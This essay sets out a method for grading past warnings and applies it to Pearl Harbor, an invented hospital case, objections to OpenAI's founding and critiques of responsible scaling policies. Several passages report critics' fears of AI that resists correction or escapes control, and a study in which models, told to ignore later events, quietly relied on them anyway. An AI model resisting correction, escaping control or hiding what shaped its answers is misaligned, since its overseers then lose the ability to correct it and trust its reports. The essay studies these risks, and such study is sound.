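In 1941 American intelligence could read Japanese codes, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December was a surprise. To explain why, Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarises her explanation as being that Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. Other people blamed negligent officers in the Pacific or suspected a plot by the president.

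Much of the noise that drew attention away from Hawaii was correct evidence about other targets. On 27 November Washington sent the navy's Pacific commander a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the possible targets, but not Hawaii. Japan attacked the Philippines and Thailand within hours of Pearl Harbor.

In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers read the message, but Japan was also asking about ships in Panama, the Philippines and elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that Japan always asked about a port it planned to attack, and also asked about 80% of the ports it did not plan to attack. A request would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If a historian kept only the Honolulu message, the record would contain no requests without an attack, and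 the ratio would look infinite.

A historian therefore has to count the warnings that failed, which are the evidence for the bottom half of the ratio. Counting them does not always excuse the people who were surprised. If the request about Pearl Harbor was much more detailed than the others, it should be compared with equally detailed requests, which may have been few. Signals can also share a source. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later analysis of Pearl Harbor, has the analyst revise the probability of an attack with each signal while allowing for whether the signals are "independent or correlated".

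### A grading procedure

The historian should take these steps in order, leaving the outcome until last.

1. **Fix the dated text.** Find the earliest surviving copy of the warning and keep its hedges.
2. **Extract the links and conditions.** List each causal link, the observation that would have contradicted it, and the alternative with which the warner was comparing the decision.
3. **Collect the rival and failed objections.** Take every objection to the same decision from a fixed period, including those that predicted a different harm, and list the routes by which the harm could have come about.
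4. **Record the uptake.** Note who responded before the outcome, what they said, and what they stood to gain or lose.
5. **Compare with the outcome.** Only now set the stated route against the actual one and estimate the ratio.

The third step guards against selective quotation. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot biased news writing, counts it as a sign of hindsight bias when a writer quotes early warnings selectively and ignores the uncertainty of the time.

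Ordinary web search is a poor way to carry out the first and third steps, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages from before the opening dates of 393 forecasting questions. Google returned at least one page that revealed important later information for 71 per cent of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81 per cent. One page, a missile database first published in 2017, appeared in a search limited to dates before November 2021 but listed launches up to 2023. In other cases the old article was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it revealed the answer.

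*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found the problem less severe. It estimated that about 1.65 per cent of the system's search results contained later information, with no material effect on its accuracy. But if the leaks were independent, a historian who read a hundred pages at this rate would have an 81 per cent chance of meeting at least one, and one can be enough to reveal the outcome.

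The order of search results can also mislead. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. They suspect that search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later. A search for objections to a past decision may similarly favour those that came true, so complete sets of minutes, letters or archived comments are safer sources.

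### Two warnings about a hospital

In an invented case, a hospital plans to replace the pagers that summon its emergency team with a phone app. It asks staff for comments and receives 40 objections. An electrician writes:

"The app needs the Wi-Fi, and the east wing's routers aren't on the backup generator. In a power cut, calls from there won't get through and nobody will know. Keep the pagers until that's fixed, because they have their own batteries."

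A surgeon writes: "This app will kill someone. Junior doctors get so many messages that they ignore their phones."

The hospital goes ahead. Four months later the power fails in the east wing, a nurse's call never reaches the team, and a patient dies.

| | Electrician | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated links** | The power fails, the routers stop, and calls go missing unnoticed | Doctors get too many messages and ignore a call |
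| **Comparison with keeping the pagers** | Explicit: pagers work in a power cut | Implied: doctors pay more attention to pagers |
| **Uptake before the death** | The head of IT confirmed that the routers had no backup power but thought power cuts too rare to matter | Six colleagues agreed, as they had when the surgeon opposed the last three new systems |
| **Match with the actual route** | Every link | None, because the phones never rang |

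The other objections concern flat batteries, software faults and out-of-date contact lists, among other things. Together with the electrician's and the surgeon's, they give five main ways for a call to go unanswered. If these are equally likely and each objection had a 5 per cent chance of coming true by luck, the earlier calculations apply. The surgeon predicted a death but not how it would happen, so the ratio is at most 1.1. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability that the death was foreseeable from 50 per cent to 52. Doctors may ignore their phones, but this death is not evidence that they do.

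The electrician also named the route, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Suppose an informed opponent would confirm the main link 60 per cent of the time if the harm was foreseeable, but only 15 per cent of the time if the electrician had named the right route by luck. The reply from the head of IT then has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 10, which raises the probability that the harm was foreseeable from 50 per cent to 91 per cent.

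### Overlapping criteria and uncertain weights

The criteria overlap, so multiplying their ratios can overstate the evidence. A specific warning, for example, is easier to compare with the actual route and easier for colleagues to confirm. If a historian gave a warning a ratio of 3 on each of the four criteria, multiplying them would give 81. If each criterion after the first added a factor of only 1.5, the correct figure would be about 10.

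To avoid counting the same strength twice, the historian should ask how probable each new finding is given the findings already counted. The electrician's specificity therefore has no separate factor, because it is already counted in the number of routes a guesser would have had to choose from. The comparison with the pagers has no factor either, because it bears mainly on whether the warning was a reason to keep the pagers.

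The weights are also a matter of judgement, and most of the percentages above are invented. A historian can deal with this by trying other reasonable values. If the chance that someone would name the route of a foreseeable harm was between 50 and 95 per cent, and the reply from the head of IT was worth a factor of 2 to 6, the electrician's ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 17. The ratio also depends heavily on the number of routes, which is a good reason to list them before looking at the outcome. With 20 equally likely routes instead of five, naming the right one would be worth a factor of 8.4 rather than 2.4.

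Reporting the electrician's ratio as 9.7 would be misleadingly precise. A rough scale is better, such as weak for ratios below 2, moderate from 2 to 10 and strong above 10. The boundaries are arbitrary, and the electrician's range crosses one of them, but the electrician's warning is better evidence than the surgeon's under any of these assumptions. In real disputes, where nobody can count the routes so neatly, an ordering like this may be all the evidence supports.

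### Graders who do not know the outcome

Loose weights are most dangerous when the grader already knows the outcome, because the grader can easily choose weights that make a famous warning look good. The best remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the outcome do the first four steps. Even then, the request itself can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 asking whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Someone who receives a single old memo about a hospital app will similarly guess that the app failed. The historian should therefore mix the memo with objections that came to nothing, including objections to decisions that turned out well.

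Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could process thousands of objections quickly, but most were trained on text that describes the outcomes. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast the answers to 477 questions using only what people knew before January 2023. The models did better on questions settled before their training ended than on those settled afterwards. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of this difference, and only a third of it for politics. About 98 per cent of the models' written reasoning did not mention later events, so a reader would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

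Some of the remaining difference may come from legitimate background knowledge rather than memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training ended. Four of them still did significantly better on the older questions, although they could not have memorised any of the answers. Models have more background information about events close to the end of their training, and simply comparing earlier and later questions cannot separate the effect of this information from that of memorised answers.

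Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a partial memory can help. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given an event a 20 per cent chance, and it happened. The Brier score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. If partial memory moves a model's forecast halfway from 20 per cent to certainty, the forecast becomes 60 per cent and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. On their account, memory helps most with outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered well, which is true of many famous disasters.

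Checking the grader's reasoning helps a little. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits a model's explanation into individual claims and looks up when each became public. A historian could do the same with a human grader's notes. But the method can't detect knowledge that influences a grade without appearing in the explanation, and Li and colleagues seem to have found that kind of influence.

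A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on English text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war, as those of a reader unaware of the outcome might. However, some later text slipped into the training data through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The model can give some details of the war and of the division of Germany afterwards, as Levine and colleagues acknowledge, so it would be poorly suited to judging warnings about Pearl Harbor.

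For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text more strictly and tested the resulting model on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Events after 1913 were more surprising to their model than earlier ones, as they should be, while an ordinary model showed little change. They still say that it is difficult to remove every trace of later knowledge from scanned books.

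For recent decisions, the twelve models in *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cover most of the years in which people objected to OpenAI, MIRI's research and voluntary scaling policies, but they are unlikely to recognise a good argument about AI research. Each was trained on text up to a different year, from 2013 to 2024. The models are small, and the three whose results Yan and colleagues highlight scored 23 to 24 per cent on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing would score 25. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes date-limited models about three times as large that come close to ordinary ones on common-sense reasoning. But when Yan and colleagues gave the academic test to a date-limited model of that size, it also scored 23 per cent.

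Even a much better model of this kind would not be an informed contemporary, so its approval of a warning would not count as uptake. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person from the past, partly because the model depends on which writings survived and which of those people chose to digitise.

For now, people who know the field but not the outcome are better graders. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests whether a model can recall what happened when given only a date. Similarly, a historian can ask people what they know about the decision before showing them any of the objections, and set aside the grades of those who know how it ended. If everyone who understands the subject knows the ending, as is likely with OpenAI, the historian can at least publish all the objections and the list of routes, so that a sceptical reader can recalculate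 the ratio with different weights.

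## Objections to founding and funding OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

Nearly everyone who could judge the early objections to OpenAI knows what happened next, so it helps to examine the decisions, texts and responses from that time before considering the outcome.

### What the founders and the funder were betting on

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that many people considered the leader in advanced AI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation of emails made public through a later lawsuit and OpenAI's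 website.

When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, its founders gave the public a second reason for founding it. Musk told an interviewer that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Altman said that if somebody misused one AI, the many others would contain it, much as most humans contain the bad ones. Altman also promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

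The founders' private plans were more cautious. In June 2015 Altman expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to release. In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Early critics could read the interview but not the emails, so they were attacking a stronger commitment to openness than the founders had made to one another.

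The founders had therefore decided to start a new laboratory and to publish its work. Open Philanthropy made a third decision in March 2017, when it announced its $30 million grant. It wrote that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would take the board seat and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want.

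Open Philanthropy knew of only two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building AI that would transform society. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. After OpenAI's more recent statements, it said, the two no longer clearly disagreed.

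### Alexander's objection to openness

In *Should AI Be Open?*, published six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a group of rich people in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they mailed every household instructions for building one from car parts. If anybody built it slightly wrong, it would destroy half the world.

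His argument about AI used two characters, Dr Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give him a lead. But if Dr Good publishes his work, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr Good is still testing, so the most careless developer determines how fast everyone moves.

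Alexander stated two conditions for this to be a disaster. The first was a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it in about a month. He pointed out that evolution took millions of years to produce early humans with spears but only tens of thousands more to produce humans with nuclear weapons. Researchers might similarly need only a few basic principles, after which adding more simulated neurons would be enough to get the rest of the way. The second condition was that such an AI would be hard to control. Computers do what people tell them rather than what people mean, a powerful AI might resist correction, and tests on a weak system might not reveal how a strong one would behave.

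He accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. Unlike many objectors, he also compared the alternatives. He considered the harms that openness might prevent, such as one company dominating AI or the rich getting better versions of it, and judged them all much less bad than human extinction. But he gave no probability for either condition, so a reader could not tell how likely he thought the disaster was.

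Near the end he wrote that, after talking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was "heating up" and that several careless teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI then looked to him like "an act of desperation" by people who needed some way to get ahead. That impression complicates his own case, because if careless teams were already close to the front, keeping research secret would gain Dr Good much less time.

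He ended by saying he hoped OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. He was asking for selective publication, not for them to close the laboratory.

### A reply within the hour

On 2 January 2016, somebody sent Musk a link to the essay. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea", that there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was very dangerous, and that the essay set out some of the more obvious ones. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, replied less than an hour after Musk received it.

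Sutskever restated the argument and did not dispute it. He wrote that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build unsafe AI. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup."

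Sutskever's email is unusually good evidence that the warning was understood and taken seriously. He was one of the people making the decision, he wrote privately and long before any outcome, and he understood the argument well enough to improve on it. Alexander had worried about the most careless person in the world, and Sutskever added that this person would also need a great deal of hardware. The email shows that he regarded the risk as real enough to affect what OpenAI should publish later, but not that he thought a fast takeoff was likely.

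It also shows that Alexander weighed the wrong benefit. He compared the danger of openness with the danger of concentrated power because the founders' public reason for openness was to avoid concentrating power. If openness was mainly a way to attract researchers, the question was whether better recruitment justified the risk, and nobody outside OpenAI could have asked that.

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quoted Sutskever's email to show that Musk had never expected OpenAI to publish everything. The quotation in the main text begins after the sentence about the essay and stops just before the remark about recruitment. Someone who read only this excerpt would not learn that Sutskever was answering a warning.

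The sender's name remained hidden until the trial in Musk's lawsuit. A document from the case, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails (2026), identifies him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. His endorsement was well informed, since few people knew more about the subject, but it was less disinterested than it had seemed. He ran OpenAI's main rival, and three weeks earlier Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. Historians can rely more on Sutskever's response, because he had strong reasons to dismiss the essay.

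The essay probably did not change OpenAI's plans, because Altman had proposed limits on publication before Alexander wrote it. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted a similar answer for a magazine's fact checker, saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The essay did reach people whose decisions it concerned, including Open Philanthropy, which listed it among the sources for its grant.

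### Hoffman's two branches

The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to OpenAI's existence as well as its openness. He considered separately the case where OpenAI and DeepMind were working on something relevant to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and the case where they were not.

If they were, OpenAI made a race more likely. DeepMind had been so far ahead that it had time to stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. Now it had a credible competitor. Each team would trust itself more than its rival and worry that the other might release a dangerous system first, so both would be tempted to skip safety work. By publishing its results, OpenAI would also help create more competitors, some of them less concerned about safety. Like Alexander, Hoffman thought the main danger came from a fast takeoff, which would leave no time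 to correct mistakes.

If they were not, OpenAI would divert money, time and talent from organisations working directly on the long-run problem, such as MIRI. People who wanted to work on AI safety would find OpenAI first, because it would dominate the field's public image. Karnofsky would spend time there that he could have spent elsewhere. Hoffman expected safety organisations to eventually find it harder to raise money. He wrote that he considered this second scenario more likely.

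His companion post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), said the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money was "nominal" for OpenAI and that the real benefit was a safety-minded funder's approval.

Both branches of Hoffman's argument are specific enough that someone could have checked within a few years whether DeepMind had started to hurry, whether new competitors were using OpenAI's published work, and whether MIRI's income had fallen. In the first branch, Hoffman also describes an alternative in which DeepMind keeps a comfortable lead. But he assumes that DeepMind would have used the lead to be careful, mostly on the evidence that it had put some resources into safety research.

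Hoffman also reported that he had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and had found no one who would defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own view, although they often tried to construct the best case for it. This report is useful because he published it in 2017, when they could have contradicted him. But it is a critic's account of private conversations with an unstated number of people in a small community, and they may have been reluctant to defend OpenAI to someone who plainly disliked it.

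Some well-informed people had shown by joining OpenAI that they thought it worthwhile. Hoffman himself named two who worked there on safety, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, Hoffman's former housemate. They could have joined while thinking the original idea a mistake, just as Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI after rejecting its argument for openness. But Open Philanthropy's judgement was not independent of theirs. It disclosed that both men were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

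The objections were not independent. Hoffman cited Alexander's essay and a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, on the dangers of sharing AI technology. Alexander had relied on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Hoffman also recommended. A historian should therefore count their objections to openness as one argument.

Machine-learning researchers seem to have been less impressed. One commenter on Hoffman's post said most of them regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks". Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, replied that colleagues there took the long-run problem seriously but could not see how models that struggled with simple language tasks would suddenly become superintelligent. These are anecdotes, but they suggest the experts who rejected the warnings mostly disputed that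 the danger was close, rather than the claim that publishing or racing would make it worse.

### How far events followed the stated routes

Both critics feared an AI that escapes control. No such catastrophe had happened by late 2026, so the comparison can cover only the steps that were supposed to lead to one.

| Stated link | What had happened by late 2026 | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexander:** OpenAI publishes everything it develops | It published much of its early research, then became less open | Partial |
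| **Alexander:** a careless developer copies the work and skips the testing | Other companies used published research, but only those with a lot of hardware could compete at the front | Partial |
| **Alexander:** AI becomes superhuman in about a month and resists control | Progress was fast but took years | Untested |
| **Hoffman, race:** OpenAI becomes a close rival to DeepMind | It did | Full |
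| **Hoffman, race:** published results create more rivals | Former OpenAI leaders founded two of the main ones | Partial at most |
| **Hoffman, race:** the rivals hurry and neglect safety | They hurried, but how much safety suffered is disputed | Partial |
| **Hoffman, diversion:** OpenAI's work is largely irrelevant to superintelligence | Its methods became central to attempts to build it | None |
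| **Hoffman, diversion:** safety organisations find it harder to raise money | MIRI received a much larger grant from the same funder within months | None, on this evidence |
| **Hoffman, diversion:** talent and attention go to OpenAI | Some did, including people who worked on safety there | Partial |

The first row matters most for Alexander's reputation, because people sometimes remember him as predicting that OpenAI would go wrong. He warned that OpenAI would share too much, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that later reached a court. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk's lawsuit alleged that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. If OpenAI's later secrecy was a harm, Alexander had recommended a milder form of it.

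OpenAI's reasons for becoming less open are hard to separate, because secrecy protects a company's commercial advantage as well as the public. Sutskever correctly predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, but if the commercial motive was stronger, his explanation was incomplete.

The cost of hardware also weakened the second link in Alexander's argument. He imagined Dr Amoral downloading the plans and putting them in his supercomputer, and he compared AI to software that anyone can copy almost for free. But by early 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Alexander's guess that a few principles and many more neurons would produce much greater intelligence now looks perceptive, but he overlooked how much the extra neurons would cost. That cost kept out most of the careless people he was worried about, but a careless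 company with rich investors could still pay it.

Hoffman predicted new competitors but not how they would arise. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk started xAI. Keeping OpenAI's papers secret would not have stopped either company, because the founders took their experience with them. Hoffman had also expected some newcomers to care less about safety, but he had cited Amodei, among others, as evidence of OpenAI's good intentions.

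There is better evidence that the laboratories hurried. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and urged them to fill the company with "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, which draws on the trial documents, quotes another message warning of a bad future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Hoffman had described this kind of distrust. However, none of these messages shows anyone skipping a safety test.

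ABC News reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified at the trial that a "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he also described concern at Google DeepMind about being in a race it could not leave. Russell is eminent, but Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour. He was also speaking ten years after the founding, so his testimony is evidence of what happened rather than of what people could have foreseen.

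### The for-profit company that neither critic predicted

OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, with a cap on investors' returns. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The move to profit-making is the most famous part of the story, but neither Alexander nor Hoffman warned of it. Their essays deserve no credit for foreseeing it, even though both criticized OpenAI and many people disliked the change.

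Musk came closest. In November 2015 he told Altman that the planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company alongside a non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) uses this email to show that he questioned the non-profit from the start. His stated reason was that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives. OpenAI's leaders say they changed the structure because they could not raise enough money for computers as a non-profit. If Musk had predicted that the structure would not last, his email would have been lucky dissent, because his reason had little to do with why it changed.

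Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. PBS reported that he vowed to appeal. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI maintains that he had agreed in 2017 to a for-profit structure and left the negotiations only after the others refused him full control. The verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI's account is correct, and it has no bearing on either critic's argument. The case is valuable to historians because it made dated emails public, although each side had reasons to choose the ones that helped it.

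### Whether the race was coming anyway

The main defence of founding OpenAI, found in Altman's May 2015 email, is that if somebody was going to build advanced AI regardless, staying out would not have prevented the danger and would have left Google in charge. Alexander's remark about competition supports this defence and is especially credible because he was a critic.

The emails add some support. In February 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying researchers, including a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year to someone who had joined OpenAI instead. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 of the processors used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and a laboratory that small can hardly have been the reason for Google's spending.

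But companies could compete in AI research without competing to build superintelligence. In 2017, Open Philanthropy could name only two companies that clearly met its description, one of which was OpenAI, and a possible third. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". This supports Hoffman's claim that DeepMind had a comfortable lead. The disagreement is therefore about whether some other company would soon have closed the gap. The best evidence on that would be spending plans at Google and Facebook from before December 2015.

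Suppose, for illustration, that there was an 80 per cent chance of a similar race by 2026 without OpenAI. Then there is only a 20 per cent chance that founding it made the difference. Even so, the race might have started several years later without OpenAI, and Hoffman could fairly reply that those years would have been valuable. Altman also moves too quickly from the claim that someone will build AI to the claim that it is better to build it first. Everyone in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they go faster than any of them would like.

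The case for the grant is stronger on this point than the case for the founding, because OpenAI was already 15 months old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant. OpenAI says that Musk stopped paying during the negotiations of late 2017 and that another donor covered salaries and running costs. This suggests that OpenAI would probably have survived without Open Philanthropy's $30 million too.

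The grant was significant, though Hoffman had reason to call it nominal because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments. OpenAI says the non-profit actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If the total was about $135 million, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of it. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 processors to 5,000, at a cost of roughly $17 million to $18 million over the following year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. Hoffman underestimated the grant's share of OpenAI's funding, and the larger share strengthens the first branch of his objection.

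### The argument from accumulated hardware

People at OpenAI in its early years also argued that faster progress was safer. Computers keep getting cheaper even when AI research is slow. If researchers discovered a powerful method late, they could immediately run it on all the accumulated hardware, called a hardware overhang, and AI might improve very suddenly. Discovering the method earlier, when hardware was expensive, would spread the improvement over more years and give people time to react.

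In a July 2017 email, Sutskever said he expected the hardware for training AI to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he had been right, a method discovered four years late could immediately have run on hardware 10,000 times as fast. But he was using the forecast to ask for a larger budget, not to make an argument about safety.

This is a serious reply to Alexander because it implies that OpenAI made his first condition, a fast takeoff, less likely. OpenAI might even be partly responsible for the slower progress he failed to predict. The reply is hard to test, since nobody can observe whether a sudden jump would have happened without OpenAI.

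The reply's weakest assumption is that hardware would have improved at the same rate anyway. Successful AI products create demand for better chips, so earlier AI progress can speed up hardware too. It also leaves less time for safety research. In 2017 the safety field was so small that an extra year might have produced few results, which favours the reply, but a small field also needs years to recruit and train people. It is at least plausible that OpenAI reduced the risk of a sudden jump and still increased the overall danger.

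The argument does not appear in the founders' 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives*, where their reasons for starting are that AI was inevitable and that they wanted to distribute power. Historians should treat a justification that became prominent after a decision as carefully as a warning that became prominent afterward.

### Grading the objections

Alexander's essay does well on three of the criteria. He named the steps, stated the conditions and compared the alternatives, and a founder of OpenAI conceded the central point within weeks. The fourth criterion, whether the harm came about by the route he predicted, cannot yet be judged because the disaster has not occurred and his conditions have not been met. The essay is strong evidence that a careful person in December 2015 could see the risk of publishing everything, but not that anyone could have foreseen OpenAI's commercial success,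 its secrecy or its quarrel with Musk.

A proper ratio would also have to include the objections that nobody remembers. Alexander's essay alone drew 798 comments, which a historian could read to count the other dangers people predicted.

Hoffman's first branch partly came true. OpenAI became a close rival to DeepMind, and both companies came to feel that they were racing. Some of this was already visible when he wrote. He reported, rather than predicted, that people "now widely regarded" OpenAI as a credible competitor, and he said that nearly everyone who thought seriously about AI risk feared an arms race. Suppose a critic in 2017 would have named this route 80 per cent of the time if the harm was foreseeable, and 40 per cent of the time if it was not, by repeating a common worry. The likelihood ratio is then 2. Hoffman's report that nobody would defend OpenAI might raise it to 3, and doubts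 about whether the race would have come anyway could bring it back below 2. This puts the evidence near the boundary between weak and moderate.

Hoffman thought the second branch more likely than the first, but it proved less accurate. Its condition wasn't met, because OpenAI's work turned out to be highly relevant to advanced AI. Its prediction about money could still have come true, but in October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million, seven and a half times its grant of the previous year. One grant doesn't show what safety organisations would have received if OpenAI had never existed, and Hoffman was right that OpenAI would take up some of Karnofsky's time. Still, quoting only the first branch would be as selective as quoting only one of Ross Anderson's four Y2K figures.

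Open Philanthropy was right on the question that separated its reasoning from Hoffman's second branch, since OpenAI did become extraordinarily important. That is a reason to think the board seat was worth buying, but the seat's value depended on what Karnofsky could persuade the company to do, and there is little public evidence about that.

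## Objections to voluntary scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

Karnofsky was also involved in the second bet. In 2023 he worked on the idea of a responsible scaling policy with METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, adopted the first such policy that September. In February 2026 it dropped the policy's best-known promise, to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. Critics had doubted the promise from the start, but they disagreed about how it would fail.

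### The plan

METR explained the idea behind voluntary scaling policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. A developer would say which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, test for those abilities regularly, and stop scaling up its models if one of them gained such an ability before the safeguards were strong enough. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If it could not, it would have to stop developing more models with that ability.

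METR thought that voluntary scaling policies could win support both from people who feared AI and from people who thought the fear was premature, because companies would stop scaling only if tests found something dangerous. It also hoped that lawmakers would later draw on the companies' experience.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, described the later steps in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), which he posted under the name evhub:

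1. Companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain abilities, and to resume only when they meet safety targets.
2. Governments turn these promises into binding regulation.
3. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to tell whether a powerful one is safe.
4. Governments make that check compulsory, and companies that cannot pass it have to stop.

He offered this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast. He started with companies because voluntary commitments had often shaped later regulation. He thought that if 80 per cent of companies kept to a standard and the rest did not, governments would know what to do. He also thought companies would give up possible profits from future models more readily than profits they were already making.

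The promise to pause therefore had to work without legal backing only until governments passed laws. Supporters did not claim that promises would be enough. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary action "isn't enough" and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

On its page, METR also states that voluntary commitments "will be insufficient to adequately contain risks". But METR revised that paragraph on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a substitute for regulation. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a copy on a discussion forum, appears to preserve the earlier wording. It lacks the sentence and calls the policies "one of the most promising paths forward". Treating the current page as the September original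 would therefore date the sentence a month too early and miss that METR added it in response to critics.

### How critics expected the promise to fail

Siméon Campos, who had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, posted the most detailed objection under the name simeon_c. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he complained that the policies set no numerical limits on risk. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a certain class of model could survive on its own outside the company's control, but "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos pointed out that if such a model did survive, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been very unlucky.

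He also attacked an escape clause that METR had suggested. It would let a developer keep scaling if the developer believed its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

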